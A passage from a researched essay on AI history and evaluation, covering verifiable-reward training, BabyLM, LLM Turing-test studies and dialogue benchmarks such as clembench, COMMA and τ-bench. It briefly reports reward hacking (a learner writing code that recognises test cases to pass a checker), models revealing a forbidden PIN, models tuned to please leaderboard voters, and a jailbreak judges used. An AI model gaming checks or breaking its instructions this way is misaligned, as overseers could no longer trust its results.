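A model's weights could instead be changed after each conversation, but training on new material can damage what the model has already learned. According to *Nested Learning*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the researcher Ali Behrouz tries to prevent this by updating different parts of a network at different rates, so that some adapt quickly while others preserve core knowledge. A later paper of his, *Language Models Need Sleep*, adds an offline mode for consolidating memories. In the roadmap, the Learner could similarly "take a nap" to replay recent experiences and reorganize what it knew.

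Products that learn this way are still mostly a hope. In a 2026 Hindustan Times interview, *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models*, the researcher Sara Hooker described current models as "static, monolithic and optimised for the average." She has a commercial interest in saying so, because her company raised $50 million in February to build models that keep learning.

### Answers that a program can check

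Developers have meanwhile returned to rewards, in a form that resembles the scripted Teacher. A language model tries to solve a mathematical problem or write a program, and a second program compares the answer with a stored one or runs some tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this method with its report on the model DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. The checker gives attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to

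*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it solutions written by people. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The roadmap's Learner started with random bits, so it would almost always have failed every attempt at a real problem and learned nothing. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and sometimes succeeds unaided, so it can start with real problems.

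The checker and the Teacher both work without people and can wait until the end of a long piece of work to give a reward. With either one, a learner can pass the check without solving the problem, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. Unlike the Teacher, the checker doesn't converse, give hints, or name what the model has just done. Its problems don't have to build on one another, and developers usually report the final accuracy rather than the number of attempts the model needed. Learning also normally stops before anybody uses the model.

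It is unclear how much new ability the rewards create. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with rewards did better with few attempts, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. In those experiments, the rewards mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

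### The BabyLM Challenge

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, but language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. In the BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on 100 million words, or 10 million in the smallest track.

Many entrants in the first round tried a curriculum, such as giving the model simple text before difficult text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though some brought modest improvements, and that the winners used a better network design. This is evidence against the idea that ordering material by difficulty is enough, but weaker evidence against the roadmap, whose lessons depended on the Learner acting and getting a response.

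Originally, entrants could let a model read the same text as often as they liked. In the 2024 round, entries with more computing power tended to do better, which didn't suit a contest about learning from little data. Under the rules described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), models on the leaderboard may now read at most 100 million words in the smallest track and a billion in the others, counting repetitions, which usually allows ten passes through the text. Entrants must also submit copies of the model saved during training so that the organizers can measure how fast it learned. The roadmap had also called for scoring learning speed. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on work in the smallest track, considers such experiments at least as valuable as the ranking, because researchers can control what the models read and follow how they learn.

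In 2025 the BabyLM challenge brought back the teacher with an interaction track, announced in *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Models in this track learn from a teacher, which can be a larger language model and can adapt the material to the student. The word limit applies to the student but not to the teacher's original training text.

*Once Upon a Time* (2025) tested this kind of feedback on small models that write stories. A larger teacher model rated the stories for readability, coherence and creativity, and the ratings served as rewards in the student's training. One million words of this practice improved the student's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary prediction. Part of the saving comes from the rules, which don't count the huge amount of text the teacher needed to become a good judge of stories. Still, the need to script every lesson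 had held up the roadmap, and a teacher of this kind removes that need because it can respond to work that nobody anticipated.

### The roadmap and the outcome

| What the roadmap wanted | What happened | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in natural language | Largely achieved, but long instructions can fail | An explanation raised GPT-5's score from 83.6% to 96.7% in one task that Gupta and colleagues set. Petty and colleagues found that models nearly guessed on large grammars. |
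| New tasks from a few examples | Partly achieved | GPT-5 completed 77.9% of strings in random languages, and a simple lookup program completed 91.7%. |
| Fewer explicit rewards over time | Roughly the reverse in training | DeepSeek added rewards after the model had learned from text without them. Users can correct a model in words. |
| An interface of single bits | Not adopted | Models read tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that commas between letters, which made the tokens uniform, lowered accuracy. |
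| Lasting memory for new skills | Mostly missing, with notes and long inputs as substitutes | Hooker still called models static in 2026. |
| Learning from as little data as people | Not achieved | The 2026 BabyLM Challenge still treats learning from 100 million words as a research problem. |

One interpretation of this record is that Mikolov and colleagues put the steps in the wrong order. They wanted a machine to learn basic skills first and get access to everything people have written later. Language models were first trained on a wide range of text, which gave them most of the basic skills and made rewards far more useful. Mikolov and colleagues had briefly considered a fixed-size network with "immensely large capacity", which fairly describes a large language model. They preferred a network that grows because they weren't sure that an unstructured one would develop a useful organization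 by itself.

The success of language models shows that the proposed order wasn't necessary for conversation. Nobody knows whether the school would have worked, because nobody wrote all the lessons or built a Learner to take them.

The other interpretation is that the roadmap called for a different machine, one that learns as fast as a person, and that nobody has built it yet. GPT-5 had read more than any person could, yet it did worse on the random languages than a program that only looks up letters. Even so, many of the uses the roadmap described did not need such a machine. Language models already help newcomers get started in a scientific subject, and ask about their background when told to.

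Mikolov seems to have come closest of the three researchers to a public verdict, and he leans toward the second interpretation. In his talk *Language Modeling and Artificial Intelligence*, Mikolov (2021) said it was unclear how much progress the field had made toward truly intelligent language models. He wanted new models that learn continually and without explicit supervision, generalize to new tasks from limited data and form a long-term memory, which were the roadmap's main requirements for a Learner. He gave the talk before ChatGPT, but the gaps he listed are still at least partly open.

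His opinion carries some weight because he helped start the other approach. In TU Delft's interview *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*, he said that he had generated text with a neural language model in 2007 and knew at once that it was the future. He also criticized researchers for all heading in one direction, and argued that AI should be able to grow more complex by itself, as life did through evolution. His own recent work is more practical. According to Lupa.cz's *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu*, his company BottleCap AI modifies existing language models to use fewer tokens, on average nearly 39% fewer for a version of Google's Gemma.

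In June 2020, a few weeks after the GPT-3 paper, Baroni gave a talk called *Is compositionality overrated?* With that title, he questioned whether compositionality, the ability at the center of the CommAI tasks, deserved so much attention, though the talk's summary still describes neural networks' failure to generalize to new combinations.

The two interpretations lead to different expectations about continual learning. If developers can add it to existing language models, the same kind of machine will have gained the roadmap's abilities in a different order. If continual learning requires a new kind of network, Mikolov was right that something essential was missing. Researchers can use GoodAI's condition for gradual learning to check, as long as they remove all trace of the earlier tasks from the model's input before giving it a new one.

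## 2024 to 2026: models pass the Turing test

The language models of 2025 mainly lacked a lasting memory, which a five-minute Turing test doesn't require. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who did the work at UC San Diego, found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) that judges could no longer tell the best models from humans. They released their first results in March 2025 and the full study, which added a longer version of the test, in May 2026.

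They had started with an easier game, in which the judge talks to a single hidden player and decides whether it is a person. With two colleagues, they found that judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time when the models had instructions to play a character. But a judge in that game can mistake a machine for a person by calling nearly everybody human. In Turing's game, the judge talks to two players and knows that exactly one is a machine. When other researchers ran that version with older language models, judges caught the machine more than 90% of the time.

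### Two conversations at once

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everybody played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge's screen looked like a messaging app split down the middle, with a person on one side and a machine on the other. The judge wrote first to both, in messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the judge chose which player was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The machines delayed each reply according to its length, presumably so that their speed wouldn't give them away.

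The language models played with one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character after testing five prompts and seven models. ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, also played, to check that the judges could recognize a weak machine.

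The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 35% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 22% |

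(The paper and the press give 36% for GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt and 21% for GPT-4o. The paper's own counts of wins and losses come to 35% and 22%, but the difference doesn't matter.)

### Why the mark is 50%

Judges choose between one person and one machine. If they could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the human half the time, so the threshold for indistinguishability is 50%. Turing predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, which sets the threshold at 30%. By that standard, both models would have passed with the Prolific workers even without the persona, and ELIZA would have come within three percentage points of passing.

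Judges who aren't paying attention would also produce a score of about 50%. ELIZA's low score shows that these judges could tell some machines from people, but Llama's result is still rather weak evidence of indistinguishability. Undergraduates picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. A larger experiment might have found that they could spot it slightly more often than not.

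GPT-4.5 has a different problem, because judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. A judge who learned to distrust the more convincing player would have caught the machine in nearly three games out of four. Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from the people it played against, though the judges drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, and that a machine can beat most of them at this just as it might beat most of them at writing poetry. They also point out that the human players, unlike GPT-4.5, were not told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, which might have helped them.

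### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new Prolific workers and conversations of exactly 15 minutes to find out whether judges merely needed more time. A typical conversation had 22 messages instead of eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games, Llama in 56% of 151, and ELIZA in 17% of 95.

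Both language models therefore passed again. GPT-5's lead over the people was barely statistically significant. Its rate was lower than GPT-4.5's 76% with the same kind of judge, but because the model had changed, it is impossible to tell whether the extra time explains the drop. Llama is a better comparison because the model, the prompt and the source of judges stayed the same. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, which could be chance, but judges who talked to Llama for longer in the short games were also right more often. More time may help judges somewhat, though 15 minutes was clearly not enough for them to identify either model reliably.

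### Small talk and gibberish

Judges made small talk about the other player's day, job or other personal details in 61% of the five-minute games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined when he wrote about chess problems and arithmetic. In 19% the judge asked whether the player was human.

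Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense, said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few judges used these methods. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much writing about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that they can easily imitate someone who has felt it. They caution that the judges who typed nonsense may have been better judges to begin with. But Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish for exposing his own Loebner Prize program in 1991.

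The judges' reasons also had little to do with intelligence as people usually understand it. The judges most often mentioned the player's writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. One of the most reliable reasons for calling a player human was that the player didn't know something, so a machine now has to withhold much of its knowledge to pass.

Knowing about language models or using chatbots often did not help participants identify the human. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus life, but they still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 69% of games.

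### Finnish judges, pictures and machine judges

Other researchers have since varied the language, the task and the judge. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish. The researchers had expected a smaller language and its culture to make imitation harder, but the judges' final verdicts in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges also gave verdicts during the conversations. Across all 178 of these assessments, they were undecided 24% of the time, compared with 8% at the end, so they became more decisive but not noticeably more accurate. With so few games, however, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong.

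In October 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a much larger study that went beyond conversation. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three used language (conversation, word association and writing captions for pictures), and three used vision (estimating colors, detecting objects and predicting where people look). Harvard's *Can You Spot the Bot?* explains that the study included pictures because people online now do much more than exchange text. The team ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. An early version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), appeared in the same month as ChatGPT.

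The researchers concluded that machines are getting closer to people, which on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean getting better. For example, a program that estimated colors more precisely than any human eye would be easy to recognize as a machine. In word association, as in Robert French's "Flugly" question, a machine succeeds by having the associations people have.

*When machines judge humanness* replaced the human judges with seven language models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge could ask a hidden player, either a person or another model, up to ten questions. In 238 tests, the judges recognized a machine as a machine only three times. On average, they gave the machines an 88% probability of being human, compared with 78% for the people.

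The three successes are weaker evidence than they seem of how well the machines imitated people, because these judges were inclined to call everybody human. Games with a single hidden player have this weakness. The gap between 88% and 78% is more informative, since a general inclination to say "human" would have raised both figures equally. The model judges relied on the same sort of evidence as people did, most often citing how authentic the player's personality or emotions seemed. Whatever makes a model's answers persuasive to people evidently persuades other models too.

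### What passing shows

Jones and Bergen think the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is, and their table supports them. GPT-4o with the plain prompt did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and translate between languages and ELIZA can only rearrange what people type. A good test of intelligence would have given them very different scores. GPT-4.5 scored roughly twice as high when its prompt described a character, though its weights were the same. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the models can appear humanlike but are less good at working out for themselves how to do so.

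Judges picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human in 23% of its games. Some explained that it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. These judges were paying attention, but they expected a machine to be as polite as a modern chatbot, and ELIZA benefited from not resembling one. Its score therefore doesn't necessarily support the more dismissive explanation that the judges were bad at their job.

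Careless judging also can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. Suppose 46% of verdicts were pure guesses and judges were otherwise always right about ELIZA. That would give ELIZA its 23%. If judges guessed in the same share of games with GPT-4.5, those guesses would contribute 23 points, and judges would have to have picked GPT-4.5 in about 93% of the remaining games for it to reach 73%. Guessing pulls every score toward 50%, so it would have lowered GPT-4.5's score.

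Critics have a stronger case against the persona. An introverted young person can plausibly give short answers and know very little, and Eugene Goostman's makers presented their program as a 13-year-old for much the same reason. The machine also had to write only about four of the eight messages in a typical five-minute conversation. Jones and Bergen answer that superficial tricks can't make a machine win, though superficial faults can make it lose, because it has to seem more human than an actual person about half the time. Their answer is largely convincing, since ELIZA relied on such tricks and was judged human far less than half the time, and in the longer games the machines had to keep up the character for about 11 messages. The result therefore shows a real ability to converse, but only in a role that demands little knowledge and with judges who mostly made small talk.

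*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, cites GPT-4.5's 73% as a sign that the answer to Turing's question is probably yes. It also cites gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, proofs worked out with leading mathematicians, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. It concludes that, by reasonable standards, there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

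The Turing test contributes the least to the comment's argument, which depends on its other evidence. Most of the judges who chose GPT-4.5 as the human never asked it to reason about anything, whereas proving a theorem is evidence of an ability to reason even if the prover can't pass for human.

One critic objected that these tests treat a person and a language model as black boxes and compare only their outputs. People built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token, while nobody fully understands how a human mind produces answers. This resembles Ned Block's argument, but Block would have counted a program as intelligent if it had its own methods of solving problems, and knowing that a network learned by predicting tokens isn't enough to determine which methods it learned. The objection would be stronger if the critic could show that those methods are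 unintelligent.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, disputes some details and answers the question in the comment's title with yes in one sense and no in another. This is reasonable as long as people mean different things by general intelligence, but it also means that passing the test has not settled the question Turing wanted it to replace.

The test is much better as a measure of deception. It shows directly whether a model can make people believe they are talking to a person, which matters to anyone worried about fraud or fake companions online. Even for this purpose, the results may not last, because judges compare each player with what they expect of people and machines, and those expectations change. If people come to associate slang and shy one-line answers with chatbots, models using the same persona could start to lose.

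### Bets and forecasts

Someone who bets on a milestone has to specify it more exactly than Turing did. He mentioned five minutes of questioning, but not who the judges should be, how much they should know or whether they should gain anything from being right. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter objected to calling the 2025 result a pass because of the test's conditions. Jones and Bergen's figures show that such conditions can change the result. If the machine must win at least half its games, Llama with the persona passes with Prolific workers but fails with undergraduates, and GPT-4.5 passes only if its operators may describe a character to it.

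The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Jones and Bergen cite the bet among the many variations of the test, but they ran what they consider the standard version, so their result decides the bet only if their experiment also satisfies the bettors' rules. They suggest that the test might be harder for machines if conversations lasted an hour or more, if judges were experts in AI or psychology, or if judges could practice and find out afterward whether they had been right. A machine that wins with students after five minutes could fail under any of these conditions.

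The forecasting website Metaculus asks when "weakly general AI" will arrive, and the question relies on a test in the style of the Loebner Prize. Nobody has held that contest since 2019, so somebody would have to organize a suitable test, or whoever settles the question would have to accept a substitute such as Jones and Bergen's experiment. A forecaster who believes existing models would win the right contest could still reasonably give a late date, because nobody seems likely to hold it.

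## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks made of dialogue and interaction

In the Turing tests of 2025, a model won by seeming human, and most judges only made small talk. Other recent tests set a task to complete through conversation, such as getting a partner to guess a word or exchanging a customer's keyboard. The model doesn't need to pass for a person, and a program can score whether the task was completed.

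### Dialogue games with a scripted referee

*Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) describes a student who takes a written language exam and then talks briefly with a friend outside. The exam can be narrow because everybody knows that the student also uses language in daily life. A program has no daily life, so a good exam result doesn't show whether it can use language with somebody else to reach a goal.

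Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, therefore proposed testing programs with dialogue games. These have a clear beginning and end, and the players try to reach a set goal mainly by producing and understanding language. The designer first decides which abilities a game should test, such as keeping track of what the other player already knows. SHRDLU's conversations about blocks would count as a dialogue game. Schlangen took the criticism of such toy worlds seriously and proposed making the games harder one feature at a time, for instance by moving from typing to speech or from a fixed scene to a changing one.

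*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) turned the proposal into a benchmark. One of its games is Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using it or certain related words. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) shows part of a game in which the model Llama 3.1 405B played both roles. The word was "ugly", and "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive" were forbidden. The first player described something "not pleasing to the eye", the second guessed "eyesore", and the referee asked for another clue.

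The referee is an ordinary program that explains the rules to each player, passes messages between them, and ends the game if a player keeps breaking the rules or leaving out a required label such as "CLUE:". The guesser has three attempts, and a correct guess on attempt *n* earns 100/*n* points, so guessing "ugly" on the second attempt would have earned 50.

The clemscore, the overall result, is the percentage of games that a model finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by its average quality in those games and divided by 100. For example, *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, finished 28.57% of its games with an average quality of 41.70, for a clemscore of 11.91. Its main problem was therefore following the rules. GPT-4 had the opposite problem with the word puzzle Wordle in 2023. It finished every game, but its average quality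 was below 4 because it hardly ever found the word. GPT-4 could already hold a conversation, so skill at Wordle is evidently not a prerequisite for that.

GPT-4 had the best clemscore in 2023, at 59.48. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.8 for GPT-5.4 and 84.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 on 14 games in English. The set of games has changed, so these scores are not exactly comparable with the 2023 score. People averaged 86.93 for quality on four of the original games, compared with 82.23 for o3-mini, the best model on the leaderboard in 2025. The benchmark is probably close to saturation for the strongest models.

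Hakimov and colleagues also ran the same games in 30 languages, which helps separate skill in a language from skill at the games. Mistral-Large-3 scored 54.6 in English but only 12.3 in Maltese. A bad translation could have caused the drop, since language models produced the translations and native speakers checked them in only six languages. But GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese, so the Maltese games were clearly playable.

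A clemscore describes a pair of players, and a model may do better with its own clues than with another player's. In completed games of Taboo in 2023, the average quality score was 94 when GPT-4 gave clues to GPT-3.5, but 63 when they swapped roles. Schlangen considered games with human partners the most informative kind of evaluation, though they cost more and are harder to repeat.

Dialogue games can also be used to train models. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on seven games and tested it on new rounds of those games, eight unfamiliar games and several ordinary benchmarks. Training the model to imitate successful games improved its play in new rounds of the same games but weakened its other skills. Training it through play and rewards, using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, produced more even improvement without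 loss of other skills.

That is better evidence that the games work as a training ground than a high score on the games themselves, because it shows the effect on other abilities. The LM Playschool Challenge, a 2026 contest, tests the same idea with secret games. According to *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), its final evaluation includes 360 rounds from families of games that the entrants have never seen.

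### Half the information each

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, one player looks at a bomb while another reads the manual for defusing it. *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea into ten kinds of puzzle for two models. One model, the solver, sees a picture of the puzzle and can act on it, while the other, the expert, has the instructions but not the picture.

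Suppose the solver sees four wires, colored red, blue, red and yellow from top to bottom, and has to cut the right one. It tells the expert the colors. The expert's manual says to cut the last red wire if there is more than one red wire and the serial number ends in an odd digit, so the expert has to ask for the serial number, which the solver had no reason to mention. The number is 559262, which is even, so the expert reads on. The next rule applies only if there are no red wires. The one after that says to cut the first wire if exactly one wire is blue, so the solver cuts the first wire.

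The players have ten turns and may make three mistakes. They get partial credit on puzzles with several steps, and the table shows the average percentage earned.

| Players | Wires | Password | Memory | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, with GPT-4o as expert | 100 | 80 | 50 | 69 |
| Two copies of o4-mini | 99 | 60 | 5 | 54 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 98 | 2 | 31 | 42 |
| Random actions | 57 | 0 | 15 | 19 |

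The figure of 54 for o4-mini is doubtful, because its scores on the ten puzzles average only 44. Its lead over GPT-4o may therefore be about two points instead of twelve. The human players were the researchers who designed the puzzles, so most people would probably do worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

On COMMA, two models trained to reason at length, R1-OneVision and LLaVA-CoT, did slightly worse than choosing actions at random. Ossowski and colleagues observed that such models often tried to solve the puzzle without consulting the expert, perhaps because their training problems had always included the necessary information. This is a weakness in an assistant, which often has to ask a person about something it can't see. Passing COMMA is plausibly a prerequisite for that kind of work, but a solver can also fail because it misreads the picture.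 Giving one model both the picture and the manual would show how much of the difficulty comes from communication.

The scoring rules also need care. In a puzzle about a cash machine, GPT-4o and Gemini had the highest success rates but also revealed the PIN most often, which their instructions forbade. A separate efficiency score combines success with brevity. Pressing buttons at random without saying anything scores 0.32, while o4-mini, which reasons at length, scores only 0.15.

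### Serving a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on customer service. One model plays a customer and follows instructions that the other model can't see. The other model plays the agent, which has the company's rules and can look up or change records in the company's database.

In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent has to confirm who the customer is, find the order and check what is in stock. The shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with a colored backlight, and the agent learns only by asking that the customer will accept one without a backlight. The shop allows only one exchange request per order, so an agent that exchanges the keyboard right away can no longer exchange the thermostat.

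At the end, a program compares the database with the state that a correct conversation would have produced. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, and the pleasantness of the conversation does not affect the score.

A company also needs to know whether the agent will succeed every time. Yao and colleagues therefore measured pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%.

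GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of only about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, a difference that the average success rate doesn't show.

A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telephone support in which the customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode. As in COMMA, the side with the instructions can't see the device. OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 on these tasks in August 2025, about two months after the benchmark appeared, and Anthropic reported 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sierra, the company behind the series, has since added banking tasks in which the agent must search through about 700 documents. The best model initially completed about a quarter of the banking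 tasks.

High scores on such tests can overstate an agent's ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. In many of those tasks, the right decision was to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged, as doing nothing does.

Scores can also be too low. Anthropic described a customer who wanted to change a flight on a ticket that didn't allow changes. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules allowed an upgrade to a better class, after which the ticket could be changed. The benchmark counted this as a failure because its designers hadn't thought of it.

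τ-bench can still serve as a threshold in a modest sense. A shop could decide to use an agent only if its pass^8 on realistic exchanges is above 99%. Such a result would settle whether the agent can do that job, as long as real customers resemble the simulated ones, but not whether it is generally intelligent.

### A game without instructions

Chollet wanted to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The benchmark consists of small games on a grid of colored cells, with no written instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

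The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline:

score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system could therefore finish every level and still have a score near zero.

Under the CommAI rule, a learner's score was the number of new tasks it mastered in a fixed time. Both this rule and ARC-AGI-3's count failed attempts from the beginning, so trying everything lowers the score. But a CommAI learner that took twice as long would lose half its score, whereas under ARC-AGI-3 it would lose three-quarters. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, while Mikolov and colleagues had considered using a clock. Earlier CommAI tasks were also supposed to make later ones easier to learn,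 but ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, so it doesn't show whether a system gets better at learning games in general.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the best language model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3. A system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would also score 62.7%.

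Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the program that connects a model to the game and controls what it sees of earlier moves. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the 62.7% comes from a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike. The other harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's input. Only the lower score is suitable for comparing Astra with other models, and the difference between the two doesn't show improvement over time. The gap suggests that Astra's main difficulty on the standard harness was using its earlier moves, since it could learn the games almost perfectly with the other harness.

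OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The result is good evidence that language models can now learn unfamiliar games efficiently. But ARC-AGI-3 is not a threshold for general intelligence, because learning a game on a grid requires no conversation, long-term memory or knowledge of the world.

### Votes in open chat

Visitors to the website LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, type any message they like, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula like the one OpenAI used to learn from people's rankings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

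The ratings cover far more subjects than a set of scripted games could, and visitors bring their own questions. But as Schlangen and colleagues point out, nobody controls what the visitors ask or who they are.

Visitors also vote for the answers they like, which aren't always correct. In April 2025, Meta announced that a version of Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place. That version wrote long, cheerful replies full of emojis, and it was not the one Meta had released to the public. The released version came 32nd when it was added to the ranking.

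Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result benefits from luck. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the study, but this effect follows from the arithmetic.

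The ratings measure what the site's visitors prefer. They become a worse measure of anything else when companies also use the site to train their models, because the models can then learn to please voters without becoming more capable.

### Everything in the whole wide world

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. After many rooms of sorted objects, he finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

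Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. Researchers had chosen the tasks largely because they were available, and nobody had shown that they represented all of language or vision. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because there is no list of all possible tasks from which to draw a fair sample.

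Burden gives a mathematical reason for the difficulty. People can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, for example by asking a model to solve an equation in the form of a Latin poem. If requests vary in ten ways, with ten options for each, there are ten billion combinations. A thousand test questions would cover one in ten million of them. Testers can still generalize if similar requests lead to similar results, but they have to show that this is true of the system they are testing.

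Schlangen thought dialogue games avoided part of the objection. Raji and colleagues had complained that many language tests actually measured how many facts a system could recall, and a game can limit the knowledge it requires. That works for a game about colored shapes but less well for Taboo, where players need knowledge of the world to describe a word. Limiting the knowledge required also doesn't show that 14 games represent conversation in general. The clembench website describes the score more carefully, as an indication of how well a model follows detailed instructions and simulates goal-directed conversation.

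The 2025 review by Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity in barely half of the articles it covered, which suggests that such care is uncommon. The benchmarks came from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and about a quarter of them used whatever material was convenient. For instance, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators usually have easy numbers, so a model's score on them may not predict how well it handles harder numbers.

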